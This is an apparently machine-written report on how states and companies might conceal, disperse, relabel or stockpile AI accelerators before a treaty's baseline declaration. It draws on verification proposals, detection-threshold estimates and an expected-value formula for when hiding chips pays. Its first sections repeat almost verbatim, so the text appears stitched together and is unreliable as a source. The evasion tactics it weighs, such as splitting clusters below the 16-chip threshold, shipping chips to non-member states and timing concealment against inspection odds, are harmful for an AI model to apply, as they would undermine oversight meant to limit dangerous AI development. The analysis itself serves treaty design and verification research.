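# Concealing and relocating AI accelerators ahead of a baseline declaration

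## What a baseline declaration is and what can be done before it

A baseline declaration is the first full list of AI chips that a state would submit under an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence. Inspectors would measure every later change against it. No such agreement exists, but if governments negotiate one, states and companies will know the declaration is coming. They may have months or years to buy chips, ship them abroad, relabel them in records, split them into small groups or hide them. Researchers disagree about how many chips could be concealed this way. Much of the evidence comes from older arms control treaties and the enforcement of chip export controls, so it applies to a future AI agreement only by analogy.

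### Why agreements would count chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Training repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, and leading developers use thousands of chips at once for this. Better algorithms help too, but they are only information. Chips are easier to track because each one has a serial number and a buyer, and large numbers of them need a building with a heavy power supply.

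Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base much of their proposal on that difference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task). Their draft treaty would forbid large training runs, and nobody can verify such a ban without knowing where the chips are. They think locating the chips is practical because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the factories depend on. Scher and colleagues concede that China has its own emerging supply chain.

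Chips differ in speed, so counting them requires a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

Everything after the first count is bookkeeping:

stock today = declared stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed

Inspectors can watch additions and removals as they happen. Under Article VI of the draft, for instance, they follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. But they have only the party's word for the declared stock until somebody checks it. Suppose, for illustration, that a state owns 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and declares 900,000. Over the next three years it adds 300,000 under supervision and destroys 100,000 in front of witnesses. The register now stands at 1,100,000 and every declared building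 holds exactly what the register lists, but the true total is 1,200,000. Checking the later entries, however carefully, will not reveal the missing 100,000.

Scher and colleagues argue that an error in the first count matters even if new chips soon far outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total. I think they are right, though a hidden stock wears out, since their own notes put the life of an AI chip at typically a few years. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year, so until the chips fail, each one becomes more useful to whoever hid it. Their draft would restrict research into better algorithms partly for this reason.

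## What a baseline declaration is and what can be done before it

A baseline declaration is the first full list of AI chips that a state would submit under an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence. Inspectors would measure every later change against it. No such agreement exists, but if governments ever negotiate one, states and companies will know the declaration is coming. They may have months or years to buy chips, ship them abroad, relabel them in records, split them into small groups or hide them. Researchers disagree about how many chips could escape declaration this way. Much of the evidence comes from older arms control treaties and chip export enforcement, so it applies to a future AI agreement only by analogy.

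### Why agreements would count chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model step by step, and leading developers use thousands of chips at once to do it. Better algorithms also help, but they are only information, so they are harder to track than chips, which have serial numbers and buyers and, in bulk, need a building with a heavy power supply.

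In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base much of their scheme on that difference. They work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty would forbid large training runs, and nobody can verify such a ban without knowing where the chips are. They think locating the chips is practical because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines the factories need. They acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

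Chips differ in speed, so counting them requires a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

Everything after the first count is bookkeeping:

stock today = declared stock + chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed

Inspectors can watch additions and subtractions as they happen. For example, Article VI of the draft has them follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. But they must rely on the party's own count of the declared stock until somebody checks it. Suppose, for illustration, that a state owns 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and declares 900,000. Over the next three years it adds 300,000 under supervision and destroys 100,000 in front of witnesses. The register then lists 1,100,000 and matches the contents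 of every declared building, but the true total is 1,200,000. Checking the later entries, however carefully, will not reveal the undeclared 100,000.

Scher and colleagues argue that an error in the first count matters even if new chips soon far outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total. That seems right, though their notes put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a hidden stock loses value as its chips fail. But they also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year, so each chip becomes more useful to whoever hid it until it fails. This is part of why their draft would also restrict research into better algorithms.

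*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a system in which non-nuclear states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material and inspectors verify those declarations. Early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite being inspected. Governments later strengthened the system, and Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version. The comparison with AI chips is loose, because companies buy chips by the thousand as ordinary commercial goods, while few people trade in enriched uranium.

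### The terms of one draft

Article V of the treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what a declaration duty might look like. A party must declare every "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s combined. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on one job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore have to be declared.

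Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the threshold. The threshold also follows from the draft's limits on training. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, when supervision of a training run would begin, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the draft forbids training. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that would need more study.

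Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must find its clusters, gather them into facilities that it has declared, and submit a register. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. After that:

- the party updates the register at least every 90 days;
- any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or across a border, needs 14 days' notice and the approval of the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the draft would create;
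- broken or surplus chips count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction.

Parties may not split up, conceal or reassign chips to escape the duty. The notes also include a possible staged schedule that would start with the largest data centres. Gathering chips into declared facilities does not nationalise them. A large data centre stays where it is, under its present owner, with inspectors on site. The owner of a smaller cluster may have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

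During the first 120 days, the agreement itself would cause many chips to be moved, and the inspectorate would be approving transfers before it had a register to check them against. Article V also sets no separate baseline date, the day whose holdings the declaration must describe. The register might describe holdings on the day of entry into force, on day 120, or on some day between, and whether it included a chip that changed hands during that period would depend on the date used.

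### From first rumour to first inspection

Those 120 days come at the end of a much longer warning period. The table places the draft's terms within the usual course of a treaty.

| Stretch | What happens | What restrains the owners of chips |
|---|---|---|
| First rumour to opening of talks | Officials and companies begin to expect a limit | Existing national law, including export controls |
| Negotiation | Drafts circulate, and the likely threshold and deadline become known | The same |
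| Signature to entry into force | States ratify | The same, plus a general duty on signatory states |
| Day 0 to day 120 | Parties find, list and gather their clusters; the baseline date presumably falls here | Article V, without a register |
| Day 120 | Parties submit the baseline declaration | Article V |
| After day 120 | Parties update the register, and inspectors compare it with the sites | Article V, with a register |

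Article V sets no date for a first inspection. Inspectors may be present while parties are still gathering their chips, or may arrive after the register has been delivered.

The notice period runs from the first credible expectation of a declaration duty to the baseline date. Most of it falls in the top three rows, where no rule about declaring chips applies. The general duty in the third row comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which says that a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while ratification is pending. The United States never ratified that convention, and the duty is too general to settle whether a signatory may order more chips.

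The period before a baseline declaration could last years. START I, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, took nine years of intermittent negotiation before it was signed in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. This is only a rough guide to the pace of treaties, because missiles were government property that satellites were already watching. Two frightened governments could reach an agreement much faster.

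### Five things an owner could do first

Pre-declaration movement is any purchase, transfer, relabelling, dispersal or hiding of chips that an owner carries out in anticipation of a declaration. The definition depends on intent, which makes such movement harder for inspectors to identify because chips also move for ordinary commercial reasons.

Stockpiling means buying more chips before the count than the owner would otherwise want. For example, a ministry could double this year's order and later declare every chip. The declaration would be true, but the state would enter the agreement with more computing capacity than it would otherwise have had, and the draft lets it keep the chips under monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking customs data, since a surge of imports far beyond the known needs of declared facilities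 would point to a violation. Before the baseline, the same surge is much weaker evidence because there are no declared facilities to compare it with.

A company might move chips out of the territory that a declaration covers by shipping servers to a subsidiary in a country that is unlikely to join. Under Article V, each party is responsible for clusters within its own jurisdiction, so chips in a non-member state may not appear on any register. Article VI sets a presumption against transfers to non-members once the agreement is in force, but until then only ordinary export law restricts them.

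A party can relabel chips without moving them, changing their recorded type, owner or purpose so that they no longer match anything it must declare. For example, an inventory might list a rack of AI chips as general office computing. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they count computing capacity instead of relying on product names. This makes relabelling less effective than it would be under an agreement that listed chip models by name.

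Dispersal means splitting chips into groups too small to require declaration. For example, an owner of three eight-chip servers could put each in a separate, unconnected building, so that no group exceeds 16 chips. The 16-chip threshold is a compromise, since Scher and colleagues expect smaller clusters to be harder to find.

The remaining option is plain concealment, in which a party keeps a cluster above the threshold and omits it from the register. An undeclared data centre with 5,000 chips would be an example, and is the nearest match to the secret nuclear sites that Baker describes. A party's hidden stock is the chips it should have declared but did not.

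Whether any of this breaks the agreement depends on the date. Article V forbids none of it before entry into force, although customs or export law may. Hiding chips becomes a violation when the party submits a register that omits them, however long ago they were hidden. The same applies to a false label that keeps chips off the register. Early dispersal is harder to classify. Article V forbids splitting up chips to escape the duty, but if an owner split a cluster a year before entry into force, inspectors arriving on day one would find only small groups. The draft allows these outside declared facilities as long as nobody recombines them, networks them into a cluster or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. An early exporter may likewise have nothing left to declare.

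Article V requires each party to ensure that clusters in its jurisdiction are in declared facilities, so a company's secret cluster could put its government in breach even if no official knew about it. But an inspector's task is very different when the state is hiding chips than when a company is. If a company is acting alone, the government can help with powers that inspectors lack. It can make reporting compulsory, pull sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and send in the police. If the state itself is hiding chips, inspectors cannot rely on it to use those powers. Scher and colleagues accept that supervised consolidation may not give enough assurance in that case, and they turn to intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of suspected sites. It may be hardest to prove anything against a government that suspects one of its companies but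 chooses not to ask.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Washington and Beijing are talking about AI, but there is no public record of them discussing counting chips. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University scholar, suggested at the time that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

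Their Washington summit in September gave the dialogue two names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Both texts also provide for a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notification at most, and no talks on comprehensive AI governance.

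In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and new US chip restrictions had come only days before. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military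 AI* noted. None of these accounts of the summit describes a separate formal session of the dialogue.

The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs to 10 January 2027. According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted before the summit in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

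On that evidence, the notice period has not begun, because nobody yet has a credible reason to expect a declaration duty. But chips are already being moved for other reasons. TechRadar reported that the latest US restrictions cover Chinese customers who rent advanced processors in overseas data centres. Such rules give owners a reason to change where their chips are and whose name they are in. If a declaration duty is ever introduced, inspectors will have to distinguish these moves from those made in anticipation of it.

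## How much could be hidden: two opposed estimates

Nobody has measured a hidden stock of AI chips, because no state yet has a duty to declare any. Researchers must estimate how large one could be from ownership data, the visible signs of data centres and, by analogy, nuclear inspections. Some think the chips missing from a baseline declaration would be few enough to tolerate, while others think governments should negotiate as if a dangerous number were missing.

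### Why the missing chips might be few

Scher and colleagues are optimistic about finding large sites. They argue that a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its land area and power use, and that many such sites are already publicly known. They think intelligence services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They call the prospects unclear at 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

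Electricity explains much of this. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses roughly as much power as a small city. It needs transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. If a site uses that much power, supposedly for something else, inspectors can visit it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter for this reason.

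Smaller sites call for other methods. For foreign inspectors, Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power records as very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above. At 1,000, satellites help somewhat and power records do not help. They rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful even at 16. But the host government, which may itself be hiding the chips, can reach many of the records and most of the people. Scher and colleagues reply that even a classified project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point, so inspectors could spot-check the manufacturers' sales records. That works best for chips sold by a foreign company, because the records for chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China are also in China.

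They also expect the count to go quickly, since a few large sites hold most of the chips. They fitted a Pareto distribution, a curve in which a few big items make up most of the total, to data on AI supercomputers. Their timetable puts every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on day 1 of the agreement, every cluster above 1,000 by day 10 and every cluster above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take two years. On this timetable, the register that Article V requires by day 120 could still lack many of the smallest clusters. The curve is also biased in a way that nobody can correct, because the data include only supercomputers that somebody has found.

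Much therefore depends on what governments know before day 1. Scher and colleagues want states to use their intelligence services and exchange information voluntarily before the agreement enters into force, so that each has its own estimate of how many chips the others own and where they are. States could then immediately spot a declaration that left out a known site. They consider this preparation most pressing between the United States and China, because each would otherwise assume that the other was hiding chips. In 2025, they thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but warned that governments might build some as they came to see AI's strategic value.

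*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for using several methods at once to catch a hidden data centre. Mauricio Baker, who also wrote the study of nuclear inspection, wrote this working paper with colleagues at the research institute RAND and elsewhere, and it has not had formal peer review. It divides verification into separate tasks, such as checking that declared chips do what their owners say and checking that nobody has an undeclared data centre. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part.

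They then describe six "layers", each of which could in principle expose a violation without help from the others:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors, such as power meters, attached to the chips;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

When layers are independent, their chances of missing a hidden site multiply. If, for illustration, each of three such layers has an even chance of missing a site, all three will miss it only one time in eight.

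The technical layers would add little to the first count, however. They guard against hidden clusters with chips or servers that block forbidden work, and with a chain of custody in which inspectors follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips sold before the agreement have neither safeguard. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips "would be a challenge", though they think inspectors might retroactively establish where many of them are and who owns them. They also say people could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

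The remaining layers are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which governments can use at short notice. Secrets are hard to keep in a large project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its 2023 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, and neither list covers everyone who built or maintained the data centres. But Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might use only a small, carefully vetted group under surveillance, and that AI may take over more of the engineering. Either would weaken all three layers together, so they would no longer be independent, and the chance of missing the site would be much closer to one in two than to one in eight.

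Baker and colleagues also limit their claim to large projects. Their system is meant to detect projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they suggest that governments might find it practical to raise the threshold to hundreds of thousands of chips.

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, start from that higher number in a 2026 article for the Indian newspaper Mint. They belong to an interdisciplinary group whose report proposes a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only chips for inference, which means running an existing model. Some of these would have an approved model built into the circuits. The older chips would gradually go out of use, and the professors think the pause could last a decade or more.

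They concede that nobody may ever detect someone training a small model on a single computer. But to go significantly beyond current frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else, such as lucrative inference. On this view, a few thousand missing chips are only a nuisance, because they are too few to train the models the pause is meant to prevent.

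This argument mostly concerns known chips whose owner lies about their use, and applies less to chips that nobody has found. The professors recognise this gap, and write that countries might not keep up the pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips. Even the most relaxed of these positions therefore depends on a good baseline declaration.

### Why others would assume a hidden stock

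Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, are more pessimistic. In *How to Catch a GPU*, they ask at what size each method of enforcement stops working. If inspectors cannot tell what a declared site is doing, they can cut its power. If they cannot follow new chips, governments can halt production at the handful of factories that make them. There is no such last resort for existing chips whose location nobody knows. Without a way to find those, Koopmanschap and Barten write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". They compared eight published proposals and found that these focus mostly on chips already under control.

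In their account, whether a satellite can identify a data centre depends on its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. The chips would fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it would need a large cooling plant, which would stand out because small buildings rarely have one. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 percent of the rest. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 nothing on the outside marks the site as a data centre.

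There are also more places to check when looking for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Those figures cover only known data centres. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and the United States has millions of those customers.

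From this they conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They say inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if there is a determined effort at concealment, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The two camps nearly agree on detection. Scher and colleagues also think that sites of 10,000 accelerators can probably be found and that finding sites of 1,000 is doubtful. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Koopmanschap and Barten build on the earlier paper and, as they acknowledge, base their figure of 10,000 on a single piece of open research. In that research, Joshua Clymer wrote a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of those.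 Intelligence agencies may do better than a public program. However, the program's perfect score above 10 megawatts doesn't show that it could find disguised sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment under-investigated.

### What a million untraced chips would mean

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how many chips are unaccounted for, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them, about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, without naming companies, and 3.36 million to other owners, a mixture of smaller known firms and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They use this as a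 rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

The last step is a judgement, since the paper does not calculate how many of the 4.5 million chips someone could trace. Elsewhere it puts the number without a known owner at anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions. The unit is also unclear. The paper gives the total in "chips" and the sizes of sites in H100-equivalents, without converting between them. If the total counts physical chips of different generations, a million of them could have more or less computing capacity than a million H100s. It is safest to treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

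Untraced chips are also not necessarily hidden. A university or small cloud company has no reason to publish what it owns, and nobody is required to report chips until an agreement exists. Compulsory reporting, checked against sales records, would reveal many of these chips. Smuggled chips would be harder to find, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million had reached China by 2025.

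However, tracing a chip to its owner does not locate it. Epoch's separate survey, which covered only the largest data centres, had located only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, or some 3 million. Known owners can also hide chips, particularly on a government's orders. If, for illustration, the owners of the 15.7 million traced chips left 2 percent of them out of their declarations, 314,000 chips would be missing, none of them counted in Koopmanschap and Barten's million. Their figure is therefore not an upper bound on what a state could hide if its own companies helped.

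A working hidden fleet of a million H100-equivalents is still hard to believe. It would need about 1,000 megawatts. In one place it would be among the most conspicuous buildings in the world, and at 10,000 per site it would need 100 sites. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that each site had a 10 percent chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others. Five sites holding 50,000 H100-equivalents in total would have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of all staying secret for the year. For 100 sites the chance would be about 3 in 100,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). The possibility that someone who knew about the whole programme would defect lowers these chances further. Smaller sites would each be harder to find, but the programme would need many more of them, and more staff and suppliers.

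The calculation covers only chips in use. Chips create heat and power demand when they run, so an idle stock could be larger and stay secret for longer, though it could not train models until someone used it. The evidence fits a hidden fleet of tens of thousands of working H100-equivalents much better than one of a million. Whether tens of thousands would be tolerable depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent.

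### Which size matters

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit and about twice as fast. Each H100 then performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so:

time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵)

A thousand chips, for example, need 10²⁴ ÷ (10³ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or between 11 and 12 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations. The table gives the times that Scher and colleagues calculated for their draft's supervision and prohibition thresholds, 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The column for 10²⁷ extends their arithmetic to the level where two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would place the prohibition.

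| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ | Monitored by (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 3 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |

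For clusters of 10,000 or fewer, the deadlines in the last column fall at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a run that the draft forbids. Searching in that order is sensible, but the deadlines have no effect on clusters that nobody finds.

The two camps are relying on different columns of the table. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents breaks the agreement in 12 days, and both sides doubt that inspectors would find it. If the aim is to stop models well beyond the present frontier, the same cluster would need decades to train one, and its chips would wear out first. The Berkeley professors' figure of hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years belongs at the top right of the table. On the table's assumptions, 300,000 H100-equivalents running for a year perform about 10²⁸ operations.

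Scattered chips would perform worse than the table suggests, because the table treats each cluster as a single machine. Five hidden sites of 10,000 chips each would have to exchange data over long distances to work on one training run, which would slow it down. That slowdown may be shrinking, since Baker and colleagues note growing success in training models across many smaller clusters.

A breach of the lower limit need not be dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they expect models below it to be harmless with the algorithms of 2025, and they set it low to leave room for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, had already used about three times as much. A secret cluster that just crossed the limit would therefore at first produce a weaker model than those anyone can download.

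Better algorithms also weaken the hardwired-pause argument. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, an evader who needs 300,000 H100-equivalents today will need 100,000 in a year, about 33,000 in two years, 11,000 in three and 3,700 in four. During the fourth year, the necessary cluster would become too small for satellites to find reliably. By then, chips hidden before the baseline date would be near the end of their working life, so the danger would depend on whether their owner could replace them. The rate of improvement could also change, and the length of the professors' pause depends on it.

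These calculations all concern training. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so if a dangerous model existed before the agreement began, a much smaller hidden stock would be enough to run it. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft would then need much more intrusive controls on inference. As of August 2025, they did not think existing models were capable enough for this to matter much, but that reason for tolerating a small hidden stock will go out of date sooner than the others.

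### How much doubt a government would accept

Even if everyone agreed on how many chips could be hidden, that would not settle how many missing chips are too many. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article in the defence and strategy magazine War on the Rocks, illustrates the problem with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley writes that neither number came from a seismologist and that both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

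Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest training runs in advance, and a joint body compares reports of chip use with chip inventories. Even this would face a problem he takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. The access that reassures one side can show it the other side's weaknesses. An inspector who looks closely enough to confirm that a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing capacity and which sites do national-security work. If the inspected state restricts access, doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more inspection. Daley adds that better AI makes this worse, because software that detects violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records.

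Hidden chips are hard to find at the sizes in dispute. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can use satellites without asking anyone, but it needs access to the other country's airspace to use aircraft and help from that country's utilities to get power records. Satellites become unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the searching state then needs either spies or cooperation from the state it suspects.

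Daley thinks the bargain works best when neither side expects a small lead in AI to last. A few thousand missing chips may then be acceptable in exchange for advance warning of the other side's largest projects. If a lead could become permanent, the leading state has little reason to accept monitoring, and its rival has good reason to fear what it cannot see. Disagreement about missing chips is therefore partly disagreement about how much a short lead matters.

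In 1963 negotiators gave up on a complete nuclear test ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues cite this treaty as a precedent for starting with the largest data centres. An AI agreement could go further and set its permanent limit at the smallest cluster inspectors can find. On present evidence that is about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster just under that limit could reach 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day and 10²⁷ in a little over three years.

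## When hiding or stockpiling chips pays

An owner who could keep chips out of a declaration has to weigh what the chips are worth against how likely discovery is and what would happen afterwards. This decision can be written as a short calculation.

### The choice as a calculation

Suppose an owner considers hiding N chips. Each is worth v to the owner if nobody ever finds it, and costs c to move and keep. Inspectors find the stock with probability p. The owner then forfeits the chips and suffers a further loss L, such as fines or sanctions. Since the owner pays c either way:

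expected gain = (1 − p) × Nv − Nc − pL

Hiding pays when this is above zero, which means when

p < N(v − c) ÷ (Nv + L)

Suppose there are 100,000 chips (N), each worth $30,000 (v) and costing $5,000 to hide (c). These numbers are illustrative, though $30,000 is close to the price of an H100 in 2025. The chips are worth $3 billion, or $2.5 billion after the cost of hiding them. If discovery means losing the chips and a further $20 billion (L), hiding pays only while the chance of discovery is below 2.5 ÷ 23, or about 11 percent. If L is $2 billion, the limit rises to 2.5 ÷ 5, or 50 percent.

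A government may value a chip far above its price because a secret model could bring a military advantage. If v is $300,000 and L is $20 billion, the limit is 29.5 ÷ 50, or 59 percent, so the government would hide the chips even if it thought discovery slightly more likely than not.

The formula compares hiding a chip with getting nothing for it, which fits an agreement that seizes or destroys whatever owners declare. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners keep their chips and can go on using them for permitted work. If a declared chip is still worth d to its owner, hiding has to beat that as well:

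p < N(v − c − d) ÷ (Nv + L)

| Owner and rule (100,000 chips, c = $5,000) | v | d | L | Hiding pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial owner, declared chips seized | $30,000 | 0 | $20 billion | 11% |
| The same, weaker penalty | $30,000 | 0 | $2 billion | 50% |
| Government with a strategic aim, declared chips seized | $300,000 | 0 | $20 billion | 59% |
| Commercial owner who may keep using declared chips | $30,000 | $20,000 | $20 billion | 2% |
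| Government that may keep using declared chips | $300,000 | $20,000 | $20 billion | 55% |

Letting commercial owners keep their chips removes most of their reason to hide them, and compensating them for seized chips would have a similar effect. Neither policy does much to deter a government that wants the chips for forbidden training.

The limit also depends on the number of chips hidden. With the $20 billion penalty and the first row's other values, it is about 0.1 percent for 1,000 chips and 50 percent for a million, so a fixed penalty deters small-scale hiding much better than large-scale hiding. A penalty of $200,000 per chip would keep the limit at 11 percent for any number of chips.

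Larger stocks are also easier to find. If each site of 10,000 chips has a 10 percent chance of exposure in a year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that at least one of ten sites is exposed that year is 65 percent. That is above every limit in the table, and the risk grows the longer the chips stay hidden. The incentive to hide chips is strongest for a stock large enough to be useful and small enough to fit in a few sites.

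Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. But chips hidden before that date would be the only ones outside the system, which would make each one more valuable to anyone planning a secret training run.

The formula is only a rough guide to behaviour. It treats a 1 percent chance of losing $20 billion as equal to a certain loss of $200 million, and few finance ministers or company boards would consider the two equal. The owner also has to estimate p and may get it badly wrong.

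### How the rule sets the direction

Caps, seizure and destruction all give an owner reason to understate its chip count, because it may lose any chip it declares. Before signing the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which set ceilings on military equipment, the Soviet Union moved large amounts of that equipment out of the area where it would be counted.

A quota proportional to the baseline has the opposite effect, because a party that declares more chips may add more each year. A party can raise its baseline honestly, by buying more chips before the baseline date, or dishonestly, by listing chips that don't exist. Listing false chips is riskier, because an inspector can ask to see them at the declared building, whereas a chip missing from the register could be anywhere. Verifiers should therefore expect early buying more often than false listings.

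The draft by Scher and colleagues could encourage parties both to hide chips and to stockpile them. Its limits on training give a party that wants a secret project a reason to understate its stock. Article VI also allows the Executive Council, the draft's governing body, to cap annual chip production, leaving room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The draft doesn't set out how parties would share that production. If shares were proportional to declared stocks, and chips lasted four years, a party that declared 1,000,000 chips would get 250,000 replacements a year and one that declared 1,200,000 would get 300,000. A government could then buy chips openly to raise its baseline while hiding a smaller stock for forbidden work.

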